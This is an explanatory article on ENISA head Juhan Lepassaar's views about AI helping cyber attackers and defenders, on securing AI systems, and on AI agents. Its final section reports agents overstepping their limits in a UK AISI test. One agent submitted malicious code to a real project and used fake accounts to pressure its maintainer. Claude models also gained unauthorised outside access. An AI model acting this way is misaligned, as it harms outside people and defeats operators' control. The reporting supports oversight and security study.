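# Juhan Lepassaar on AI in cyber attack and cyber defence

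## Who Juhan Lepassaar is and what he has said about AI

Juhan Lepassaar is an Estonian official who has headed ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, since October 2019. The Athens-based agency advises and supports EU bodies and member states on protecting computer systems. AI has become a large part of cybersecurity, since language models can now search software for flaws and write programs that exploit them, and defenders can use the same models to look for the flaws first. In public statements since 2020, Lepassaar has argued that Europe must secure the AI systems it uses and that AI could strengthen its defenders. More recently, he has said that criminals are using AI to find weaknesses in software.

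Most of these statements are short, and some are only a sentence or two in a press release. It helps to know what his job allows him to say and which words are his own.

### Career

Lepassaar studied political science at the University of Tartu and contemporary European politics at the University of Sussex. In 2003 he joined Estonia's Government Office, where from 2008 he was director for EU affairs and advised the prime minister on them. In 2013 he moved to the European Commission to work in the private office of Siim Kallas, the transport commissioner. From 2014 to 2019 he was head of cabinet, in effect chief of staff, to Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Digital Single Market. These dates come from ENISA's *Curriculum Vitae* for him.

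He worked on the European Union's Cybersecurity Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), while in Ansip's office. Accounts of his role differ. ENISA's official biography, *The Executive Director*, says he "led and coordinated" the preparations and negotiations, while the interviewer in *Navigating Europe's Cybersecurity*, a blog interview from the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, wrote only that he was "involved". The Act governs ENISA, the agency he now runs. It gave ENISA more tasks and money, and a permanent mandate in place of the temporary one it began with. Lepassaar told the interviewer that the Act was "the right proposal in the right place at the right time".

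ENISA's Management Board chose Lepassaar in July 2019 to succeed Udo Helmbrecht, and he appeared before the European Parliament's industry committee on 3 September. Petitjean reported in *Candidate for position of Executive Director of ENISA, Juhan Lepassaar* that Mikuláš Peksa, a Czech Green member, questioned Lepassaar's skills because his CV listed training as an interior designer and a political scientist. Lepassaar pointed to his years with Ansip and in the Estonian Government Office. His priorities for the agency included applying the EU's network security rules, bringing experts together, learning from incidents and promoting e-health. Petitjean does not mention AI.

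Peksa's doubt still matters because Lepassaar is a policy official, and when he describes what an AI model can do, he is usually repeating what technical people have told him. In an October 2026 report of one interview, he cites unnamed "experts" for his comparison between AI and a hacker with a powerful boost.

Lepassaar took office on 16 October 2019. In 2024 ENISA's board voted to extend his term by five years, and the agency announced the extension at its twentieth anniversary. His second term began in October 2024, so it runs to October 2029.

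### What ENISA can and cannot do

The Cybersecurity Act sets out eight areas of work for the agency: policy and law, capacity-building, operational cooperation, certification and standards, knowledge and information, awareness-raising, research, and international cooperation. Rupp (2025) describes each of them in *ENISA*, a policy brief for the think tank interface. In practice, much of this work is advice and coordination. ENISA gives its opinion on EU cybersecurity law and helps governments apply it. It provides the secretariat for the network of national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which help during attacks, and it organises a large exercise every two years. It also reports on threats and assesses new technologies, and its reports on AI fit most naturally under assessing new technologies.

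ENISA drafts a "candidate scheme", a set of rules and technical requirements for certification, and sends it to the European Commission. Once a scheme is in force, other bodies evaluate products against it and issue the certificates. Under the European Union regulation, a certificate's assurance level indicates how demanding the evaluation was, not how secure the product is. The first scheme arrived in 2024, five years after the Act. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft replacement for the Act, lists the "stalled implementation" of certification among the four problems it is meant to fix. If Lepassaar speaks of certifying AI systems, his agency can offer only a draft scheme, and under the Commission's plan companies would remain free not to follow it.

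Later laws have added more practical work. In 2025 ENISA launched the European Vulnerability Database, which publishes information on flaws in digital products, including whether attackers are already using them. That year it also signed an agreement to run the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of emergency services for critical sectors and EU bodies. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes both. ENISA buys the reserve's services from private companies, so even here its staff mostly organise help that others give. It has also been preparing a single platform for manufacturers to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Its board wanted the platform running before 11 September 2026.

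ENISA's powers have important limits. Under Article 1(2) of the Act, member states keep their powers over public security, defence, national security and criminal law. Much of ENISA's help with incidents depends on governments asking for it or choosing to share what they know. None of the eight areas in Rupp's list involves supervising or fining companies, including AI companies. The European Commission's proposal would enlarge the agency, but the Commission states in it that ENISA "will not replace" the national response teams.

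Lepassaar can warn, recommend and bring people together, but he cannot order a developer to hold back a model or promise that ENISA will stop an attack on a power company. He also answers to a board on which every member state and the Commission have a vote, and the Commission proposes the candidates for his post. This probably explains some of his caution in public. When EU Cyber Direct's interviewer asked whether he wanted more money, people or powers, he replied that ENISA should "remain open and flexible", which the interviewer called a perfect diplomatic answer.

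### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a hospital lets patients book appointments through a website. A mistake in the booking software lets anyone who adds certain characters to the web address see other patients' records without logging in. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. A thief writes a short program that sends the altered address thousands of times and saves whatever comes back. The program is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to break in or cause disruption. When the software company learns of the flaw, it writes a patch, a change to the code that stops the exploit from working. The exploit still works against the hospital until the hospital installs the patch.

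An AI agent is software that uses a language model in repeated cycles to plan, act and adjust until it reaches a goal. Someone might give an agent the goal of opening a patient record on a hospital's website without a password. The agent would study the site, try an address, read the error message, change the address and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. Lepassaar gave the Estonian broadcaster ERR much the same description of agents, according to Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026), and added that people set the agents' objectives and operating limits. The person who set the goal in this example could be a thief or a member of the hospital's security team trying to find the flaw before a thief does.

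### Three questions under one name

"AI and cybersecurity" runs together three questions which have different answers, and the hospital can illustrate each of them.

One question is whether AI helps people attack and, if so, how much it speeds them up, lowers their costs or makes them more capable. In this case, the thief uses a model to find the flaw in the booking site or to write the exploit.

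Another question is whether AI helps people defend. The hospital's staff might use a model to find the same flaw, draft a patch, or notice that one visitor has requested four thousand records in an hour. A model that finds flaws well does not by itself make the hospital safer, because somebody still has to fix them.

The remaining question is whether AI systems are themselves easy to attack. Say the hospital uses a model to read medical scans, and an intruder tampers with the data so that the model misses tumours. The intruder may not need AI to do this. Much of ENISA's published work on AI concerns this problem. One of its 2023 reports examined threats to AI in medical imaging, and its *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* urged carmakers to build security into AI functions from the start of design.

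Evidence on one of these questions rarely settles another. For example, the hospital could protect its scan reader extremely well and still lose its records through the booking site.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

People often describe AI in security as "dual use", a phrase with two meanings. In EU export law, a dual-use item has both civil and military uses. Encryption software is a standard example, and a company may need a licence to sell a listed item outside the EU. In the looser sense, which is relevant to most of Lepassaar's remarks, the same capability serves both attack and defence. The agent that probes the booking site is dual use in this sense, whether or not it has a military use or appears on an export list.

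The European Commission expresses the looser idea without the phrase "dual use" when it writes that new technologies, including AI, are changing both what defenders work with and how attackers operate. Lepassaar doesn't use the phrase in any of the quotations that follow either, so "dual use" describes his argument here and is not a quotation from him.

### The record from 2020 to 2026

His public statements differ in how closely they reflect his own words. Interviews and podcasts record what he said, although readers may see only a summary or translation. He approves the press release quotations attributed to him, but press officers often draft them. ENISA's staff and outside experts write its reports, so it would be a mistake to quote them as his own words, even though he is responsible for them as director.

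- September 2020, quotation in a press release: cybersecurity is "the foundation of trustworthy Artificial Intelligence solutions", from ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, on a workshop where he also gave a keynote speech.
- December 2020, quotation in a press release: cybersecurity is "one of the bases" of trustworthy AI, as he put it when ENISA published a report on threats to AI systems, which the agency drafted with an expert working group.
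- About 2021, interview: AI has the potential to boost security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for signs of attack, he told EU Cyber Direct.
- April 2023, quotation in a press release: consumers and businesses alike already use AI chatbots, he observed in a statement that ComplexDiscovery's *Minding the Gap?* (2023) reproduced, issued with an agency report on gaps in security standards for AI.
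- June 2023, quotation in a press release: "we need to scrutinise how these systems work", from ENISA's *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?*, on a conference that coincided with four agency reports. The press picked up the line, for instance in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*.
- March 2026, podcast: he discussed with two members of the European Parliament why AI is making attacks more sophisticated, in the words of the programme summary in The Parliament Magazine's *Europe Under Cyber Attack* (2026).
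- October 2026, interview: criminals increasingly use AI models to find weaknesses in software, he told ERR, in Daily Baltic's English paraphrase, which contains no direct quotations.
- November 2026, agency report: the threat level in the EU over 2025 and 2026 was "substantial", as Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, reported from ENISA's two-yearly assessment.
- November 2026, agency warning: AI is turning cyberattacks into an industry and shortening the time before attackers exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

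This is a selection, and the jump from 2023 to 2026 does not mean that he stopped talking about AI in between.

Up to 2023, Lepassaar spoke of AI mainly as something to protect, and he talked about trust, standards and scrutiny. By 2026 he spoke of it mainly as something attackers use, and he worried about speed and scale. The obvious explanation is that the technology changed. The chatbots he mentioned in April 2023 were not yet on the market when ENISA held its workshop in 2020.

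The occasions also changed, which probably exaggerates the contrast. The early quotations come from events about trustworthy AI, where an agency head could be expected to talk about trust. The ERR interview followed months of news about AI systems apparently breaking into companies. He also did not always write about AI. His signed foreword to the June 2026 annual report covers the vulnerability database, the emergency reserve and the training of more than 75,000 professionals, without mentioning AI.

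Lepassaar's interest in AI as a defensive tool also appears early in the record, and the 2026 warnings add to that view rather than replace it. The most striking language of late 2026, about attacks on an industrial scale, comes from news coverage of his agency's findings. He is more measured in the ERR interview, where, as Daily Baltic reports it, he says the models can be very effective at finding vulnerabilities and "fairly good" at exploiting them, while fixing them often takes more time and more human work.

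## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Lepassaar's argument that AI gives attackers an advantage comes from a few sentences in his ERR interview, which Daily Baltic summarised on 1 October 2026. He was discussing cybersecurity models trained on large collections of open-source code, which anyone may read. He argued that fixing a flaw often takes more time and human work than finding or exploiting it with such a model.

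If AI speeds up finding and exploiting flaws more than fixing them, attackers will have more unfixed flaws to choose from and more time to use them. The English summary does not state this conclusion explicitly, but it follows from what the summary says.

This claim is about unequal speed, so it is stronger than saying that AI helps both sides, which is how Euronews summed up ENISA's November 2026 report. AI could help both sides even if the two gains cancelled out. Suppose a software company learns of ten flaws a month and fixes ten. If AI raises the number it learns of to forty and the number it can fix to twenty, the company fixes twice as many flaws, but its backlog grows by twenty a month and reaches 240 after a year. The danger from that backlog depends on whether attackers can find the same flaws.

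### Elections, fridges and household appliances

Two of his other warnings often appear beside this argument, though neither is really evidence for it.

In October 2023, eight months before the European Parliament elections, ENISA released its yearly threat report under the headline *EU Elections at Risk with Rise of AI-Enabled Information Manipulation*. Lepassaar said in the release that trust in the elections would depend on secure infrastructure and on the integrity of information, but he did not mention AI in the quotation. Information manipulation also differs from an attack on software, because a faked recording of a candidate does its damage without exploiting a software flaw, so no patch can stop it.

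Lepassaar warned about attacks on home appliances when he spoke to the news agency AFP in Brussels on 10 November 2026. Attackers had got into refrigeration systems at supermarkets in at least 12 European countries, and freezers warmed up in hundreds of French shops on 11 and 12 October. He said that routers could be next and "the day after tomorrow it could be home appliances", according to the AFP story carried by Tuoi Tre News, *After fridge hacks, home appliances could be next, warns EU cyber chief* (2026). He thought that all incidents could be avoided if people were ready to pay, and added that "cybersecurity is not cheap". His remarks, as published by AFP, do not mention AI.

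Tanel Tammet, a computer science professor at Tallinn University of Technology, said that AI lets attackers work much faster and lets less skilled people launch attacks. Daily Baltic's *AI is making cyberattacks easier as Estonia prepares for growing threats* (2026) reports his comments alongside accounts of a display case in an Estonian shop that reached 50 degrees and a French cold store for blood and plasma that attackers heated from minus 30 to 110. Neither account says that the attackers used AI. The fridges fit Lepassaar's argument better as an example of how slowly flaws get fixed, since a fridge or router may run for a decade without its owner ever installing an update.

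### From discovery to installation

ENISA had made the finding-versus-fixing argument in far more detail in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026), published in July after revisions through May and June with national response teams and its own board. The paper is the best available account of the reasoning behind Lepassaar's short remarks.

After a well-meaning researcher finds a software flaw, someone may write an exploit for it. The researcher typically tells the developer, which is called disclosure. The developer then writes a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install the patch. ENISA says the time between discovery and exploitation used to be years, then shrank to months, and may now be hours or minutes.

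Vulnerability discovery has changed the most. AI makes each additional flaw easier to find. ENISA cites an unnamed organisation that told the agency it had recorded about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When the organisation began using frontier AI tools, the figure rose to about 500 a day.

The figure of five hundred a day probably reflects a short burst, or a count of possible flaws that nobody had yet confirmed. Over a year, that rate would produce more than 180,000, and the whole world recorded a little over 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-November. The earlier sixfold rise over a year is easier to believe, although it still comes from one organisation.

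Writing an exploit used to take a specialist and a lot of time. ENISA quotes CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's own institutions, as saying that the newest models can chain several findings into a working attack. This makes small flaws matter more. In the hospital from the earlier example, one flaw might reveal staff usernames and another might allow unlimited password guesses. A busy security team could rate each as minor, but together they could let a thief log in.

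Researchers who find a flaw have long been able to tell the developer privately and be fairly confident that nobody else would find it in the next few weeks. The Dutch cybersecurity centre, which ENISA cites, thinks autonomous agents remove that assurance, because an attacker's agent may find the same flaw while the developer is still fixing it.

The people who read the reports are also struggling. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, shut down their disclosure programme in January 2026 because they could not cope with the volume. Many AI-assisted reports at the time were repetitive or poorly checked. ENISA has since heard from industry that the quality has improved a lot, but this helps only somewhat, because maintainers have to act on good reports instead of quickly dismissing them.

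AI can draft a patch quickly, but somebody must check that the patch removes the flaw and does not introduce another. Releasing the patch also puts everyone who has not installed it at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out where the flaw was. Attackers did this by hand for years, and AI makes it faster.

Installing patches is the slowest stage, and the delays have little to do with code. Large organisations often have a committee that approves changes to important systems, and no committee can meet in the few minutes an automated attack might take, a problem ENISA calls the "Authority Gap". Some old products no longer get patches, and small companies may have nobody responsible for installing them. A better AI model does not directly remove any of these obstacles, which is the strongest part of the case for Lepassaar's view.

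### The 15-minute and 72-minute figures

ENISA also writes that attackers can weaponise a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of disclosure, and that the median time from break-in to data theft has fallen to 72 minutes. Both figures are weaker than they look, because ENISA attributes them to industry research but cites a news item on the trade site SecurityBrief.

The numbers appear to come from Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2022 Unit 42 reported that attackers typically begin scanning for a vulnerability within 15 minutes of its announcement. Scanning means searching the internet for machines that might have the flaw, and an attacker can do it without a working exploit. The finding also predates ChatGPT, so it cannot reflect any effect of today's models. The 72 minutes seems to be Unit 42's figure for the fastest attacks it investigated,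 not the median.

Unit 42 mostly sees companies that were hit badly enough to call for help, and its parent company sells products for stopping fast attacks. The figures are decent evidence that some attackers move very quickly, but a hospital should not treat them as typical when planning. They also cannot show how much of the speed is due to AI.

### What defenders gain from the same models

Developers can search their code before anyone else has it, which gives them a large advantage over attackers. Suppose the company behind the hospital's booking website runs a model over each new version and finds the missing login check before release. The programmer fixes it that afternoon, and the company doesn't have to manage a disclosure or get hospitals to install a patch. ENISA wants developers to run such checks throughout development, and expects frontier AI to help them secure their code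 in the long run. The immediate problem is old products and open-source components that are already widely used. ENISA also fears that small manufacturers will not be able to afford the best tools.

Triage, the work of deciding which flaws to fix first, could matter nearly as much. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities, so a team that could predict which ones they will exploit would save most of its effort. ENISA recommends two existing aids. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange lets a supplier state whether a flaw affects its product. If a hospital learns that its scanner contains a faulty component but never runs the faulty part, it can fix more urgent flaws first.

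AI can also help defenders notice a break-in. ENISA cites a 2025 Unit 42 report which found that in 75% of breaches, the victim's logs already held signs of the attack. The signs were scattered across different tools, and nobody acted on them. AI is well suited to connecting scattered records, and Lepassaar said around 2021 that it could boost the teams that monitor networks. ENISA now wants those teams to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes.

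It is hard to do that with a person approving each step. In *European Commission plans to use AI to respond faster to cyberattacks*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, from a document Politico had obtained, that the Commission's IT department plans automated, AI-driven defences for high-risk attacks. The plan suggests that officials in Brussels think people alone will be too slow, though it isn't evidence that such defences work. In a July communication on AI and cybersecurity, the European Commission (2026) had argued that AI will let security teams work faster and at greater scale, and that existing models, some of them open source, can already strengthen Europe's defences.

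Automatic patching is riskier, because an update can break the system it is meant to protect. ENISA frames the choice as a weighing of probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untested update has a 2% chance of taking the hospital's booking site down for a day, an expected loss of 0.02 days. Testing it first would take a week, during which there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker uses the flaw to take the site down for 30 days, an expected loss of 0.15 days. The hospital should therefore install the update at once. For a ventilator, testing first could be the better choice, because even a minute's failure could kill a patient.

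ENISA has not really settled how far to go with automation. It says critical services may be forced into autonomous patching because human approval is too slow, but elsewhere in the same paper it asks for "human-gated" workflows. A hospital could perhaps automate patching for its booking site and require human approval for its ventilators. Somebody would still have to decide which systems belong in which group, and a small hospital may not have a full list of its systems.

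### What the 2025 and 2026 data show

ENISA's yearly threat reports are of limited help on this question. The 2025 edition covered nearly 4,900 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, according to Paganini (2025), in *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*. It states that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of the social engineering (attacks that work by fooling people) observed worldwide. "Reportedly" indicates that ENISA was repeating someone else's estimate. Even an accurate figure for such attacks would be little guide to how fast anyone finds or fixes software flaws.

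The next edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026*, covers the calendar year 2025. In its summary, ENISA (2026) describes the "continued integration" of AI into the work of criminals, state-linked groups and people who spread disinformation, but does not say how much of the recorded activity involved AI. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 51.3% of that activity. They don't normally need a newly discovered flaw. In the press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, ENISA said it expected emerging AI models to support more attacks. Lepassaar's quotation in the release is about how threats connect with each other and does not mention AI.

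The bigger problem is that no report on 2025 could have measured the effect of Mythos, which first became public in April 2026. Mythos is a restricted line of models from the American company Anthropic that are strong at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

ENISA's November 2026 assessment does extend into that year. Kitson lists its AI findings as more convincing phishing, fake audio and video, deceptive websites, faster discovery of vulnerabilities and help with writing malicious software, but gives no figures for any of them. EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) explains that the "substantial" threat rating means, among other things, that serious disruption to essential services is a realistic possibility. Member states averaged 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's index of cybersecurity maturity, and the agency judged that Europe's overall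 position had improved. Lepassaar concluded from all this that "timely information sharing and coordination" was needed, which does not amount to saying that attackers are winning.

Counts of vulnerabilities are a more direct test. Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

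The percentage of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited has held steady at 1.4%, but the number has roughly doubled. That percentage of 100,000 vulnerabilities is about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total, which was below 50,000. The percentage should have fallen by about half if attackers had been unable to keep up with the extra discoveries, and risen if AI had given them a decisive lead, but so far it has stayed the same.

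These figures support only a cautious conclusion. The 2026 share may still rise, because attackers may yet exploit flaws that entered the records only in October. The count also treats every exploited flaw as equal, although one in a popular email server can do more harm than a hundred in obscure programs. It also does not show which attackers used AI.

The evidence on fixing is clearer. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). About 4% were marked as fixed. The true figure could well be higher, because some of the reports were probably recent and a maintainer may have fixed a flaw before anyone updated the ledger. But it would have to be much higher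 to undermine Lepassaar's point that fixing lags behind.

Still, defenders found these flaws, which were in the software before anyone used a model to look for them. An unfixed flaw that the maintainer knows about is usually better than one that no defender has noticed. The ledger is quite strong evidence for his claim about speed, but much weaker evidence that attackers have gained more overall.

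### The debate over the balance

Some researchers doubt that there is a general answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A 2025 preprint on AI in attack and defence reached no single conclusion, and ENISA gives some reasons to agree. ENISA expects large organisations to be able to patch reliably sooner than small ones, so the same model could leave a bank safer and a dental practice worse off.

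The balance may also change over time. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models attacks through software flaws. In the model, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker at first, when each side has found only a few of the flaws. At high levels of investment it favours the defender, who has by then found nearly every flaw the attacker could use. But the defender benefits only if somebody fixes those flaws, which is the step Lepassaar worries about. He could accept the model and reply that Europe is still in the first phase, with years' worth of old software still to fix.

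A second group of sceptics doubts that AI has done much damage. A March 2026 paper on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the predicted AI revolution in cyber conflict has not happened. ENISA's data for 2025 give this some support, since much of the activity was crude website flooding, and Kitson reports that ideologically motivated incidents generally caused only minimal damage. Lepassaar could reply that the paper came out a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, and that the doubling in exploited flaws happened in 2026. He was also talking about criminals stealing data and disrupting services, which can get much worse without a revolution in how states fight. This reply seems fair, but it implies that damage from AI-assisted attacks will become easier to find. If it is still hard to find in the data for 2027, the sceptics will have the stronger case.

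Hans de Vries, a senior colleague of Lepassaar's at ENISA, was also cautious and thought Europe's lack of access to Mythos was no immediate doomsday. That need not contradict Lepassaar, who has described a gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities but has not predicted a catastrophe. The word "immediate" matters, because the situation may change within a year. ENISA's July paper suggests that skilled experts can already get comparable results from existing models, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may match the frontier within 9 to 12 months. Counting from the paper's publication, that would be between April and July 2027. Both defenders and criminals would then be able to use such models without anyone's permission.

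## Building AI systems securely and limiting what agents may do

Europe's hospitals, banks and power companies are putting AI into their own systems, which need protection. Protecting them was Lepassaar's main subject before 2026. He has since applied a similar idea to AI agents, arguing that they do damage when people give them too much freedom or design them badly.

### The June 2023 conference

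ENISA held its AI Cybersecurity Conference in Brussels and online on 7 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and ENISA wanted people who work on AI security to compare experiences and discuss the draft. The panels covered chatbots, research needs and certification, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, presented its approach. Digital Watch's *ENISA AI Cybersecurity Conference* also lists a session on European industry's view of using AI for cybersecurity.

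Lepassaar's five-sentence published statement opens with the line the press picked up, in which he said that scrutinising how AI systems work was necessary for both security and privacy. He added that ENISA was studying the technical complexity of AI, that "the right balance between security and system performance" was needed, and that the conference could discuss measures such as security by design. He ended by promising support for policymakers as generative AI developed. He did not mention attackers or defenders using AI, so the statement is not evidence for his later views on which side gains more.

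ENISA released four reports that day. One set out a framework for securing AI, and two examined security and privacy when AI is used to forecast electricity demand and to diagnose disease from medical images. The last identified five research needs, including better tools for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Agence Europe also highlighted a call for test beds where researchers could study and improve AI security tools.

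### Security by design, from training data to monitoring

For the hospital's scan reader, for example, security by design has to start with the training scans. An intruder who relabels a few hundred tumours as healthy tissue could cause the finished model to miss tumours, an attack researchers call data poisoning. The developer should record where each scan came from and restrict who can change its label.

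The model needs its own tests. Someone may be able to alter a scan so slightly that a radiologist sees no difference but the model gives the wrong result. The developer should test for this before release. It should also check any ready-made model it builds on, because an intruder may have tampered with that model.

Most of the product is ordinary software, such as the server that receives the scans and the page where doctors log in. This software has the usual vulnerabilities and needs patching. A thief who wants patient records will probably find it easier to use a stolen password than a doctored scan.

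When the hospital installs the system, it decides what the system can access. The scan reader only has to read images and write draft reports, so the hospital can block it from sending email, deleting records or browsing the internet. This limits the damage if another protection fails. After installation, staff should keep comparing its results with radiologists' diagnoses, since a new scanner or an updated model can make it less accurate even without an attack.

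ENISA's framework arranges such measures in three layers. For the scan reader, the general foundations would be passwords, patches and secure servers. The AI-specific measures would deal with poisoned data and doctored scans, and the sector-specific ones with patient safety and medical records. Polemi (2023) explained in *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)* that the framework covers a system from first concept to decommissioning, as well as its suppliers. She also warned that measuring an AI system's risks only once is unrealistic, because the system can keep learning after deployment.

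### How a protection can cost accuracy

ENISA found in its two use cases that efforts to improve security and privacy can often make a system perform worse, for example in medical imaging.

A trained model can retain traces of individual scans, and an outsider may be able to work out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. If all the scans came from cancer patients, this reveals the patient's diagnosis. One defence is differential privacy, in which the developer caps the size of the change each scan makes to the model during training and adds random noise to the total. This makes it hard to tell whether any one patient's scan was included.

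Suppose, using invented and simplified numbers, that the cap is 1 and the noise is typically about 10. A common tumour that appears in 5,000 scans can produce a combined push of up to 5,000, so the noise hardly matters. A rare tumour that appears in 20 scans can produce a push of 20 at most, so the noise is at least half as large as the signal, and the model may learn to recognise the tumour badly or not at all. Less noise would improve detection but weaken privacy.

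Lepassaar's call for balance is sensible, but he did not say who should set that balance. In this example, nearly all the loss falls on patients with rare tumours rather than common ones, and an average accuracy score would hide this.

### Standards and the laws that followed

About six weeks before the conference, Lepassaar said in ENISA's *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* that the questions AI raises come down to "our capacity to assess its impact, to monitor and control it". He argued that adequate standards would help protect AI systems and the data they process. A standard can turn a general instruction to build securely into requirements an inspector can check.

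The study behind his statement concluded that much of what applies to software could also apply to AI if someone wrote guidance on how to apply it. It found gaps where AI differs from other software, for instance in tracing data and in testing. Inspectors might also need new tools and skills to judge whether a system complied.

Two EU laws have since turned some of these ideas into duties. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, tampered ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for security.

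The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. They did so partly because the technical standards were not ready, which somewhat supports Lepassaar's emphasis on standards. On that timetable, the maker of the scan reader has about 20 months left.

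The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products more generally. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own law. The Act would therefore not cover the scan reader, but it would cover the hospital's booking software if a company sells it as a product.

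In December 2026, the booking software's manufacturer must report an exploited flaw, but the Act does not yet require it to design the product securely.

### Lepassaar's claim about agents

AI researchers and company executives warned at the United Nations in late September 2026 that people could lose control of AI, putting humanity in grave danger, according to Daily Baltic. Recent news reports of AI break-ins also included one about Australian government databases. Lepassaar told ERR that this was not an accurate description of how AI agents work.

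Lepassaar began by defining an agent as a program that runs a language model in a loop. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the person who starts an agent may not know what its fortieth step will be. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes agents in much the same way but concludes that they can increasingly function as actors in their own right.

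Lepassaar's next premise was that people set an agent's goals and operating limits. This is also true, but a goal does not determine how the agent will reach it. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, produces systems that are indifferent to the means they use and may take any route that nobody has blocked.

He added that problems arise when people give agents too much freedom, overlook what the tools can do or make design mistakes. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a case that fits this. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a coding error had let its Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings that should have prevented it. Copilot had very broad access to people's mail.

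All three premises are reasonable, but they don't show that talk of AI escaping human control is inaccurate. Someone who deliberately lights a bonfire in badly chosen conditions, such as a windy day, can still lose control of it. Lepassaar also said that agents are not conscious, but operators can lose control of an agent without it being conscious if they fail to foresee or stop what it does. The speakers at the United Nations were also warning about what AI could do in future, while he was describing how agents work now.

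Dan Bogdanov, who directs the information security institute at the Estonian company Cybernetica, had been harsher a few days earlier. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), he called talk of AI breaking into systems on its own a smokescreen for more mundane cyber and economic risks, and said it served stock-market interests. In Daily Baltic's summary of his interview, Lepassaar did not question anyone's motives.

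### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had encountered this problem two months earlier. Its security exercise required agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

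Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. In the worst of them, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic regarded the behaviour as severe.

Much of this supports Lepassaar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also makes clear that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. No purpose-built system monitored the runs as they happened. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules. The agents' route to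 the internet was already open, so they did not break out of the test environment.

Human error was even clearer in four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

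AISI did not think the faulty prompts fully explained what happened in its own test, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. The choice of model also seems to matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of 44. Some of those five may have been less capable, but excessive freedom alone would not explain the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

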